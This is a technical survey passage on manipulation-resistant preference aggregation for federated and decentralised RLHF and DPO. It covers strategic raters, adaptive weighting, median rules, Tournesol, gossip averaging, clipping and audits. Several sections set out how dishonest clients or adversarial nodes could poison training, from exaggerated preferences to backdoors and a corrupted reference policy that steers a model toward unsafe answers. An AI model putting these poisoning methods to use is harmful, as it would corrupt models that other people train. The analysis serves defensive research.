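| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Client 1 prefers A, but B has the higher median. If client 1 rates B at 0 instead of 0.7, B's median falls to 0.5 and A wins.

### Ordinary reward training has the same weakness

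A reward model trained on pooled comparisons also combines conflicting preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the rewards, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda score*. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them.

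Suppose three of five raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Answer A has a Borda score of 0.87 and B has 0.80. If one of the two raters who prefer B falsely ranks A last, A's score falls to 0.73 and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this incentive to misreport and treats collecting preference data as a problem of designing rules that withstand it.

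A client that supplies answers as well as labels can manipulate the ranking without lying. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and three of five raters prefer A. The client then adds a slightly worse copy of B, which every rater ranks just below B. Because B always beats the copy, B's Borda score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and overtakes A's, which stays at 0.6. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-copies as a weakness that can arise by accident, because language models often write the same answer in many forms.

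### Adaptive weights and how to exploit them

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared ways of combining rewards from groups with different preferences. Each client represented a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A small language model, Gemma-2B, predicted either the probability of each option or the order people would rank them in. Each client scored the predictions using a local model of its country's answers. The server combined the scores into one reward and used it to train Gemma by reinforcement learning.

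Besides the minimum, maximum and average, Srewa and colleagues tested *adaptive weights*, which favour groups that the model has served badly so far. If $h_g$ is group $g$'s past score and $r_g$ its current one, the server computes

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{j} e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}, \qquad R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

It uses $R$ as the reward only when a fairness index falls below 0.9, and otherwise uses the plain average. For one question, the index is $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The index equals 1 when all groups give the same score.

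These results are for the ranking task with the reward that Srewa and colleagues recommend. A score of 1 means the model put every option in the right place.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Score for the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
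| Adaptive weights | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weights gave the best fairness index and average score, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues say adaptive weights did best on this measure too, but the score they cite, 0.61, is the average across countries in their table. They report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. On the probability task, the two rules often gave nearly identical results. The fairness index there was often above 0.9, and above that level the adaptive rule is the same as plain averaging.

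Srewa and colleagues tested no dishonest group. They suggest testing the method on more adversarial or conflicting preferences in future work.

A dishonest group could exploit the adaptive weights by pretending to be dissatisfied. Suppose four of five countries have a past score of 0.6, and the fifth understates its scores so that its past score is 0.3. Its $\alpha_g$ is then 0.83, compared with 0.04 for each of the others. If it raises its score for an answer from 0 to 1, the combined reward increases by about 0.23. If all four honest countries did the same, the combined reward would increase by only about 0.03.

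Low reports can also switch the adaptive rule on. If four countries score an answer at 0.6 and the fifth reports 0, the fairness index for that question is 0.8. The server can't easily check whether the fifth country's dissatisfaction is genuine.

### Exaggerating a preference nobody has

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model strategic raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They describe each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as accuracy or friendliness. Rater $i$ gives each feature a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta_i^\top \phi(x,y)$. The server chooses the prompts and answers, and the rater supplies only the labels. A strategic rater labels the answers as if it had different weights.

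Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that model $\pi$ gives rater $i$ according to the rater's true weights. Let $D_i$ be the rater's honest labels, $D_i'$ any labels based on false weights, and $D_{-i}$ the other raters' labels. A training method that turns labels into a model $\pi(D)$ is strategyproof if, for every rater and every choice of $D_i'$ and $D_{-i}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i', D_{-i}))\big]$$

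Choosing the model with the highest total reported reward fails this test. In one of their examples, a rater gets its way by exaggerating its interest in a feature that nobody cares about. A version with five raters shows how. Four of them care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The fifth cares only about friendliness. Nobody cares about headings. The server can choose between two answers:

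| | Accuracy | Friendliness | Headings | Total reward if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 3.92 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Suppose the server accepts weights up to 4. The fifth rater consistently picks answers with headings, so the server infers a weight of 4 on headings. The reported total for B becomes 3.96, which beats A's 3.92. The fifth rater gains 0.1, while the group's true total falls from 3.92 to 0.1.

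The example works because one rater can claim a preference as strong as those of the other four combined. Scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would prevent this, but it would not prevent all manipulation. In a simpler example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one rater cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and B has 0.75 of feature 1 and none of feature 2. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as it likes feature 1, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins. With scaling, B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

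### Why strategyproof methods can perform badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method performs badly in some cases. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which covers voting rules that always pick the same winner from the same votes and can elect at least three different candidates. By this theorem, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

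The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from its favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from its second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Any training method that is strategyproof on all such problems would also give a strategyproof voting rule through its choice of answer, so it must follow one rater or choose from only two answers.

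Both options can produce very poor results. Suppose the method follows rater 1, who likes A best and B second, while the other $k-1$ raters like B best and A least. The method picks A, which gives the group a total reward of about 1, whereas B would have given about $k$. If the method can choose only between two fixed answers, the raters might all prefer other answers, and the total reward is then close to zero.

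Choosing at random doesn't remove the problem, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two answers. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1 to the group, instead of the shared second choice, worth about $k$. If there are many possible second choices, a rule limited to two answers is unlikely to include the shared one.

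Therefore, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total reward. That is 20% with five raters and less than 2% with the 53 raters in the Reddit summarisation data. If rewards are never negative, following a randomly chosen rater achieves at least $1/k$ of that total on average, because each rater has a $1/k$ chance of getting their best possible result. The $1/k$ limit applies to the worst case, and a group that mostly agrees may do much better.

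### The pessimistic median

To avoid the impossibility, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their *pessimistic median* method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from its comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region $C_i$ that probably contains the weights behind the rater's labels.
3. Choose a possible set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every combination to obtain the set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible medians.
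4. For each possible model, find the lowest average reward that any set of weights in $\mathcal{C}$ would give it. Choose the model for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^\top \phi(x, \pi(x))\big]$$

The method is pessimistic because it plans for the worst weights that fit the data. It relies on three assumptions.

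Rewards must again be weighted sums of known features, so representing a rater who likes humour only in casual conversations requires a separate feature for that combination.

The possible feature averages must form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The server can then treat each feature as a separate question, setting it as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if the median is negative. This is a majority vote between two options, which is strategyproof. The construction behind the impossibility result violates this assumption, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

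If the model in the headings example could adjust every feature freely, the lie would fail. The five reported weights on headings would be 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a median of 0, and the weights on accuracy would be 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a median of 1, so the server would choose maximum accuracy. But features often conflict. For example, a model can't make an answer both very short and very detailed, so the assumption that it can adjust every feature freely may not hold for ordinary text.

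Finally, each rater's comparisons must cover the features well. If none of a rater's pairs differ in friendliness, the server can't estimate how much that rater values it. The comparisons must also cover every model that training might produce, because a lie could push training towards any of them.

With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, a rater can gain at most an amount of the order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

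by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant $\kappa_i$ is large when coverage is poor. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The incentive comes from estimation error, which can change the sign of a median that is close to zero. If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof.

The loss in average reward compared with the best model is at most of the order

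$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, so a server that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. That holds if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but it can fail otherwise. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, however many raters there are. The method would raise the feature even though this lowers the average reward. A median prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores genuine strong preferences. These results are all theoretical, and nobody has shown how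 well the method works on a full language model.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found other strategyproof rules for models that choose between two options at a time. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but they take each person's reported weights as given instead of estimating them from labels. One rule is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. The votes record only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect.

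Another rule picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying doesn't help, because a report matters only if its sender is picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid giving one person complete control by using a single model that matches, or comes arbitrarily close to, the average benefit each person would get from the random choice.

A developer could also pay people for honest answers, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most payment schemes cover only one round of feedback. When rounds repeat, workers have more opportunities to misreport now to gain influence later.

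### Limiting each voter's influence

All these rules become less reliable when people rate different answers. If only one person has rated an answer, its average and median both equal that person's score, so one liar can set both to anything. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) instead ensures that removing any one voter changes each score by no more than a chosen amount $L$, so $F$ malicious voters can change a score by at most $F \times L$.

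Their basic tool is a *regularised median*. If voters give an item the scores $\theta_n$, the combined score is

$$\arg\min_{z}\ \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n}|z - \theta_n|$$

The first term pulls the score towards zero, and the pull grows as the score moves away from zero. Each voter pulls the score towards their own rating with a fixed strength, so a rating of 1,000 has no more pull than a rating of 1. With $L = 0.1$, a single voter who rates an item at 1,000 raises it only to 0.1.

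Honest voters face the same limit. The table shows the combined score when every voter honestly rates an item at 0.8.

| Number of voters | Ordinary median | $L = 0.1$ | $L = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If only three clinics have rated an answer about a rare disease, the cap keeps the answer's score well below the rating they agree on. The cap restricts three honest experts as much as three liars because the rule has no way to distinguish them.

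People also use rating scales differently. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two voters share the same underlying preferences over four items. One rates the first three at −3, −2 and 0, and the other rates the last three at 0, 4 and 6. Their full algorithm, *Mehestan*, handles this in four steps:

1. It rescales each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1. The first voter's become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the other's become 0, 2/3 and 1.
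2. It compares the gaps between items that both voters rated. Items 2 and 3 are 2/3 apart for both, so neither scale needs stretching.
3. It compares the levels of the shared items. The second voter's ratings are 1/3 lower on both, so the algorithm shifts the two sets into line. Relative to the first voter's scale, the four items now score 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3.
4. It combines the adjusted ratings for each item with the regularised median.

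A malicious voter could interfere with the rescaling as well as the final score, so the algorithm limits influence at each stage. To guarantee an overall limit of $L$, it uses a limit of $L/7$ in the regularised median. With $L = 0.1$, 56 voters must therefore agree before an item can reach an adjusted score of 0.8.

If honest voters agree and every two voters have rated enough of the same items to be comparable, the algorithm recovers their preferences once more than

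$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

voters have rated each item. With four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $L = 0.1$, that is 1,280 voters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but halving $L$ doubles the number in the guarantee.

Allouah and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings from 150 voters for 300 items. Setting $L$ to 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest, and much more accurate when some voters were malicious. But when voters rated very few items, the algorithm did worse than rescaling each voter's ratings and taking the median, because too few voters had rated the same items.

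Limiting each voter's influence doesn't make a rule strategyproof. In the algorithm's last step, a voter gains nothing by exaggerating a rating for a single item, for the same reason as with an ordinary median. But each voter's ratings also affect how the algorithm rescales other voters' ratings, so a voter might still gain by lying. Allouah and colleagues leave this question open.

### Tournesol

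Tournesol is a public website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that has calculated the site's scores since September 2023. According to a later version of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. The system estimates each user's scores from their comparisons, puts them on a common scale using a modified version of Mehestan, and combines them with a limit of $L = 0.1$ per full vote.

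To resist Sybil attacks, Tournesol gives full trust to users whose email addresses would be hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of the World Health Organization. Trusted users can pass on limited trust by vouching for others. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them a trust score of 0.13, while one who vouches for 100 fake accounts gives them about 0.76 in total. Even if the fake accounts also vouch for one another, one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust.

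Users without trust still get some influence. On each video, the system gives them at most 2 extra votes in total, plus a tenth of the trusted votes. If ten fully trusted users have rated a video publicly, any number of untrusted accounts share at most 3 votes. Those votes can shift the score by at most 0.3 in the final step. On the site's scale from −100 to 100, a change from 0 to 0.3 appears as about 29 points.

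Tournesol also favours videos that most groups find acceptable, by using a regularised 20th percentile instead of the median. If half of the users love a video and half hate it, the score stays low. But attackers need only about a fifth of the votes, instead of half, to pull a score down. In the example above, the untrusted accounts hold 3 of 13 votes, or 23%, so the limit on influence is an important safeguard.

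In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a small $L$ protected the scores when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger $L$ gave more accurate scores when most were trustworthy. The public site shows that the system can run at scale, but Hoang and colleagues don't report how it performed against a real attack. The system also scores videos instead of training a language model.

Tournesol still relies on one server to assign trust and calculate scores. *Tournesol* (2021) sets a longer-term goal of storing copies of the data on contributors' devices and calculating scores without a central server, while tolerating Byzantine participants.

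## Reaching agreement without a central server

Every combining rule described so far needs someone to collect the contributions and apply the rule. In gossip, each node averages its model with its neighbours' models, so no single operator can tamper with the result, but no one can inspect all the contributions either.

### How gossip averages

In their small trial of decentralised DPO, Jiang and colleagues arranged five nodes in a ring. The *mixing matrix* lists the weights that each node gives to its own model and its neighbours', with one row for each node:

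$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column adds up to 1, so mixing never changes the average of the five models. Suppose one parameter starts at 1 on node 1 and at 0 on the others. After one round, the values are 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25. After two, they are 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25. With more rounds, they all approach the average, 0.2.

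The *spectral gap* of the matrix measures how fast this happens. On this ring it is 0.345, so the nodes' overall distance from the average shrinks by at least 34.5% per round. Jiang and colleagues give the gap as 0.5, which doesn't match the weights they list.

Gossip copes well with nodes that temporarily disconnect or pause. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) points out that information can take other paths in such cases. A node that stays connected but never updates its state does far more damage.

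### One node that never updates

Suppose four honest nodes on the ring hold the value +1, which favours a safe answer, and node 5 sends −1 in every round, whatever it receives. With mixing alone, the honest nodes move as follows:

| Round | Nodes 1 and 4, next to the adversary | Nodes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| 10 | −0.47 | −0.14 |
| 20 | −0.81 | −0.69 |

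All four honest nodes eventually reach −1, because node 5 is the only one that never adjusts its value. If honest training also moves each of them a tenth of the way back towards +1 in every round, nodes 1 and 4 settle at −0.19 and nodes 2 and 3 at 0.15, so a single adversary still cancels almost the whole preference.

A client that always returned the same model would do this even faster under FedAvg with equal weights, because the server passes that client's influence to everyone at once. It wouldn't matter which client it was, whereas in a gossip network an adversary's position matters a great deal.

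### Why position matters more than numbers

One adversary in a ring of 1,000 nodes makes up 0.1% of the network but supplies 25% of the mix at each of its two neighbours. Two adversaries that aren't next to each other split the ring into two parts, and honest nodes in different parts can communicate only through an adversary.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) therefore measures the weight that honest nodes give to adversaries instead of counting the adversaries. For each honest node $i$, $\delta_i$ is the sum of the weights it gives to adversarial neighbours. The largest of these sums, $\delta_{\max}$, is 0.25 for one adversary on the ring, however long the ring is.

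Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, worked out where an attacker would do best to place its nodes. The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ gives the weight that reaches node $i$ from node $k$ along all paths of $t$ steps. For a set $B$ of adversaries and a set $H$ of honest nodes, they add this up over the $T$ rounds of training:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

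An attacker that knows the whole network can search for the highest-scoring positions without training anything. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested this with 50 nodes, five of them adversarial, that learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds. The adversaries either added a large fixed error to their models or planted a backdoor.

| Network | Accuracy points lost, random positions | Accuracy points lost, chosen positions | Backdoor success, random, % | Backdoor success, chosen, % |
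|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
| A few highly connected hubs | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Ring of ten tight groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |

An attacker's position made the most difference in networks with a core or hubs. A federation built around a few large hospitals might have this structure, so an attacker would gain far more by compromising one of those hospitals than a small clinic. Testing a defence against randomly placed adversaries can therefore make it look safer than it is. Targeting the best-connected nodes isn't always the most effective attack, though. In a network that linked nodes by physical distance, adversaries placed using a common measure of importance did 9.1 points of damage, compared with 15.2 for randomly placed ones.

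### Exact agreement and approximate agreement

Reliable broadcast, described earlier, gives *exact* agreement, meaning that if any honest node accepts a message, all the other honest nodes eventually accept it too. Gossip gives *approximate* agreement, in which the honest nodes' models move closer together but may never become identical.

Approximate agreement is usually enough for a model, because a tiny difference in most parameters hardly affects its answers. It also uses far fewer resources for large files, and nodes need to exchange messages only with their neighbours. Exact agreement suits short items for which no in-between value would work, such as the list of members, a decision to expel someone or the hash of a reference policy.

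Gossip doesn't require a node to send all its neighbours the same message, so an adversary can tell each one something different. He et al. describe a *dissensus* attack that uses this to keep honest nodes apart. Suppose a node's honest neighbours would together move it by +0.1. An adversary with a weight of 0.25 can cancel this by sending a value 0.4 below the node's own, which moves it by 0.25 × −0.4 = −0.1. By sending each neighbour a different value chosen this way, the adversary can stop the honest nodes from converging without sending any extreme values.

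### Limiting a neighbour's pull

He and colleagues' method, *ClippedGossip*, limits how far each neighbour can move a node in one round. The node measures the difference between the neighbour's model and its own, and shortens the difference if it exceeds a radius $\tau_i$:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\Big(x_i^t + \text{clip}(x_j^t - x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\Big), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big)\, z$$

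When the adversary on the ring sends −1 to a node at +1, the difference is −2. With a radius of 0.1, the node shortens this difference to −0.1 and moves by 0.25 × −0.1 = −0.025, instead of the −0.5 it would move without the limit. Sending −1,000 would have the same effect. After 20 rounds of mixing, the honest average is 0.75 instead of −0.75. If the honest nodes also train towards +1 as before, their average settles at about 0.88 instead of −0.02.

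Clipping also limits how far a node moves towards its honest neighbours, so a small radius slows agreement. The best radius depends on how far apart the honest nodes are. If they already agree, it is zero, because no message can bring them closer. But a node doesn't know which of its neighbours are honest, and *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises ClippedGossip for relying on that knowledge. In practice, He and colleagues set the radius from the distances to a node's closest neighbours. This radius is slightly smaller than their theory requires, but it worked well in their experiments.

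The guarantee depends on how well the honest nodes are connected. Remove the adversaries, let each honest node add their weight to its own, and call the spectral gap of what remains $\gamma$. If $\rho^2$ is the honest nodes' average squared distance from their mean, one round of ClippedGossip with a suitable radius reduces it to at most

$$\big(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\big)^2 \rho^2$$

where $c$ is a constant. The theorem therefore guarantees progress only if $\gamma > c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$. In training, when $\delta_{\max}$ is small enough compared with $\gamma^2$, the average squared gradient of the honest nodes' loss falls to the order of

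$$\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\gamma^2}\,\zeta^2$$

where $\zeta^2$ again limits the disagreement between honest nodes' gradients. Poor connections magnify the harm that disagreement allows an attacker to do.

The five-node ring does badly by this measure. With one adversary, the four honest nodes form a line with $\gamma = 0.146$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.25$, so $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$ is 11.7 and the theorem guarantees progress only if $c$ is below 0.29. If all five nodes were connected with equal weights, the ratio would be 0.31. He and colleagues give $\gamma = 0.35$ with 10% attackers as an example where ClippedGossip is provably robust, but the ring has a smaller $\gamma$ and a larger share of attackers.

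### Two communities and one link

He and colleagues also tested a dumbbell-shaped network, in which a single link joins two tightly connected groups. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. Even without an attacker, the geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only 50% accuracy in the first group. The node at the end of the link received one model from the other group and several from its own, so both rules treated the outside model as an outlier.

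ClippedGossip performed about as well as plain gossip here because it shortens an unusual contribution instead of discarding it. That could help a community with unusual preferences influence the result, although these groups held different digits rather than conflicting views of the same digits. In other networks with nine or ten honest nodes and two attackers, ClippedGossip gave the best results, followed by the geometric median.

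No rule can help if an attacker sits between two groups and can invent a whole community. Suppose everyone in group A reports 0, and group A has one link to group B and another to the attacker. In one case, group B also reports 0, and the attacker pretends to be the gateway to an identical group that reports 1. In the other, group B reports 1, and the attacker's invented group reports 0. Group A sees one group reporting 0 and another reporting 1 in both cases, but the honest average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Any estimate group A makes is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

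The earlier argument about honest disagreement and attack also applies here, except that one adversary is enough, however large the honest groups are. A membership list known to everyone would expose the invented group, but He and colleagues consider this unrealistic for nodes that know only their neighbours. They recommend adding random links. One extra link between the two halves of their dumbbell network raised $\gamma$ from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

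### Random audits

Clipping limits what an adversary can do in one round but allows it to try again in the next. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, add random checks and expel anyone caught cheating. They designed the system for volunteers who train a model together on public data:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant, or *peer*, must use.
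2. Each peer computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it.
3. The peers divide the gradients into parts, and each peer combines one part with a clipping rule.
4. The peers jointly generate a random number, which picks validators and the peers they will check. A validator repeats the other peer's computation and compares the hashes.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the computation. They ban the accused peer if it cheated and the validator if the accusation was false.

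A malicious peer has to commit to its gradient before it knows whether that gradient will be checked. With 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one check per step, a given attacker has about a 3.75% chance of being checked by an honest validator at each step. Its chance of cheating for 100 steps undetected is therefore about 2% at most.

The protocol combines both kinds of agreement. Peers agree exactly on short signed messages such as hashes and ban anyone who sends contradictory ones, and they use clipping for the gradients. A peer can also have another peer removed for breaking the protocol, such as by not answering, but it must leave too. If one of seven attackers among 16 peers does this to an honest peer, the attackers' share falls from 7 in 16 to 6 in 14, so they can't gain a majority this way.

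Gorbunov and colleagues tested seven attackers among 16 peers training an image classifier. The peers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps of the attack starting, and the model recovered. One validator per step was enough for every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which needed two. The method also worked when the peers trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on Wikipedia text.

A validator can't perform this kind of audit when preferences are private, because it can't repeat a computation on comparisons it isn't allowed to see. Even if a client revealed its comparisons, the audit would confirm only that the client had computed the gradient correctly from its labels, which could still be false. Audits could still protect steps that use shared data. In FedBis, for example, anyone with a copy of the selector could check the labels it gives to public prompts and repeat the DPO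 training on them.

Gorbunov and colleagues also suggest that new peers should do a certain amount of honest computation before their updates count. A Sybil attack then requires a lot of computation, but influence also comes to depend on computing power, which is a poor way to decide whose preferences matter.

### Decentralised DPO and reference drift

None of these methods was designed for preference pairs. Jiang and colleagues combine gossip with a DPO step on each node's own comparisons, using the update rule given earlier. In their version, D-DPO, each node $i$ can have its own reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref},i}$. Nodes with different references assign different rewards to the same answer from the same model, which Jiang and colleagues call *reference drift*. The trained model cancels out of the difference between the two rewards:

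$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}(y \mid x)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref},j}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(y \mid x)}$$

To show that drift can stop training, Jiang and colleagues describe two clients with opposite preferences about the same two answers. Each client's reference slightly favours the answer that the client prefers. The model starts out undecided, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and their average is close to zero. They say training wouldn't stall this way if the references were equal.

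That is wrong. If both clients use the undecided starting model as their reference, both margins are zero and each comparison gets a weight of 0.5. The gradients are then equal and opposite, so they cancel. The clients' preferences conflict in this example, and no common reference would resolve that.

Clients with identical preferences can still push a model in opposite directions if their reference models differ. Suppose 60% of each client's comparisons favour answer A, and $\beta = 1$. One client's reference favours B by 4 to 1, and the other's favours A by 4 to 1. The average DPO gradient pushes the model towards A with a strength of $0.6 - \sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the model's margin for A over B relative to the client's reference. If the model is undecided, $\sigma(h)$ is 0.8 for the first client and 0.2 for the second, so the first pushes towards B with a strength of 0.2 and the second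 pushes towards A with a strength of 0.4. With a shared, undecided reference, both would push towards A with a strength of 0.1.

Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to bring references back together. With a server, the *synchronised reference update* periodically sends everyone the current combined model as the new reference. Without one, *neighbourhood consensus* has each node periodically build a new reference from its neighbours' models and its own, using the gossip weights:

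$$\pi_{\text{ref},i} \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\pi_{\theta_j}$$

### What the trial measured

The trial had no adversary, and its model may have been even smaller than the 16 million parameters that Jiang and colleagues give, because the dimensions they list come to between 4 and 5 million. Three clients held mostly chatbot conversations from HH-RLHF, and two held mostly Reddit answers from SHP. From a starting value of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the losses reached roughly these levels after 50 rounds:

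| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.42 |
| Gossip, each node keeps its starting reference | 0.55 |
| Server, new common reference every four rounds | 0.62 |
| Server, no synchronisation | 0.68–0.70 |
| Gossip, neighbourhood consensus every four rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

Gossip performed best without neighbourhood consensus, the scheme meant to fix it. Jiang and colleagues explain that the scheme kept changing the target before the nodes could make progress towards it, and they suggest adapting the schedule.

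Another possible explanation is how they measured the loss. DPO loss compares a model with its reference, so when a node replaces its reference with something close to its current model, the margins return to about zero and the loss to about 0.693, however much the model has learned. With a reset every four rounds, the loss shows only the progress since the last reset. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often each model favoured the preferred answer in 60 held-out comparisons. Without added privacy noise, the two gossip methods scored similarly, which suggests that neighbourhood consensus did less harm than its loss implies.

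Resets can't explain everything, because the server method that used them still reached 0.62. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of drift. In the best gossip run, each node kept its starting reference. If all the nodes started from the same model, as is usual, their references stayed identical and there was no drift.

The other results are inconclusive. The model trained on pooled data chose the preferred answer in about 67% of the 60 held-out comparisons, and every distributed method did worse. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to protect privacy, the server method with synchronised references generally did at least as well as the one without them, but the gossip results varied too much to rank.

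The gossip nodes' models also stayed further apart than those of the server's clients, at about 0.13 compared with 0.10 to 0.12. Part of that gap may come from the measurement, because Jiang and colleagues compared the gossip nodes with one particular node and the server's clients with their average.

### What an adversary could do to a shared reference

Because the trial had no adversary, it did not test whether neighbourhood consensus is safe. A simple calculation suggests that consensus gives an adversary a second way to attack. Suppose the honest nodes on the ring give an unsafe answer 1% of the time. At a reset, an adversary sends its neighbour a model that always gives the unsafe answer. The neighbour's new reference then gives the unsafe answer about 26% of the time (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 100%).

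The reference's odds of the safe answer fall from 99:1 to about 2.9:1, and under ideal DPO training the trained model's odds fall by the same factor of 34. The neighbour's own comparisons are still honest, but DPO gives them less weight because the neighbour's model already seems to favour the safe answer by a comfortable margin relative to the damaged reference.

The adversary could behave normally between resets while the damaged reference stayed in use. Repeated resets also let the model move any distance from its starting point in small steps, which a fixed reference would discourage. Clipping could limit the adversary's effect on each new reference, but it wouldn't restore the fixed reference.

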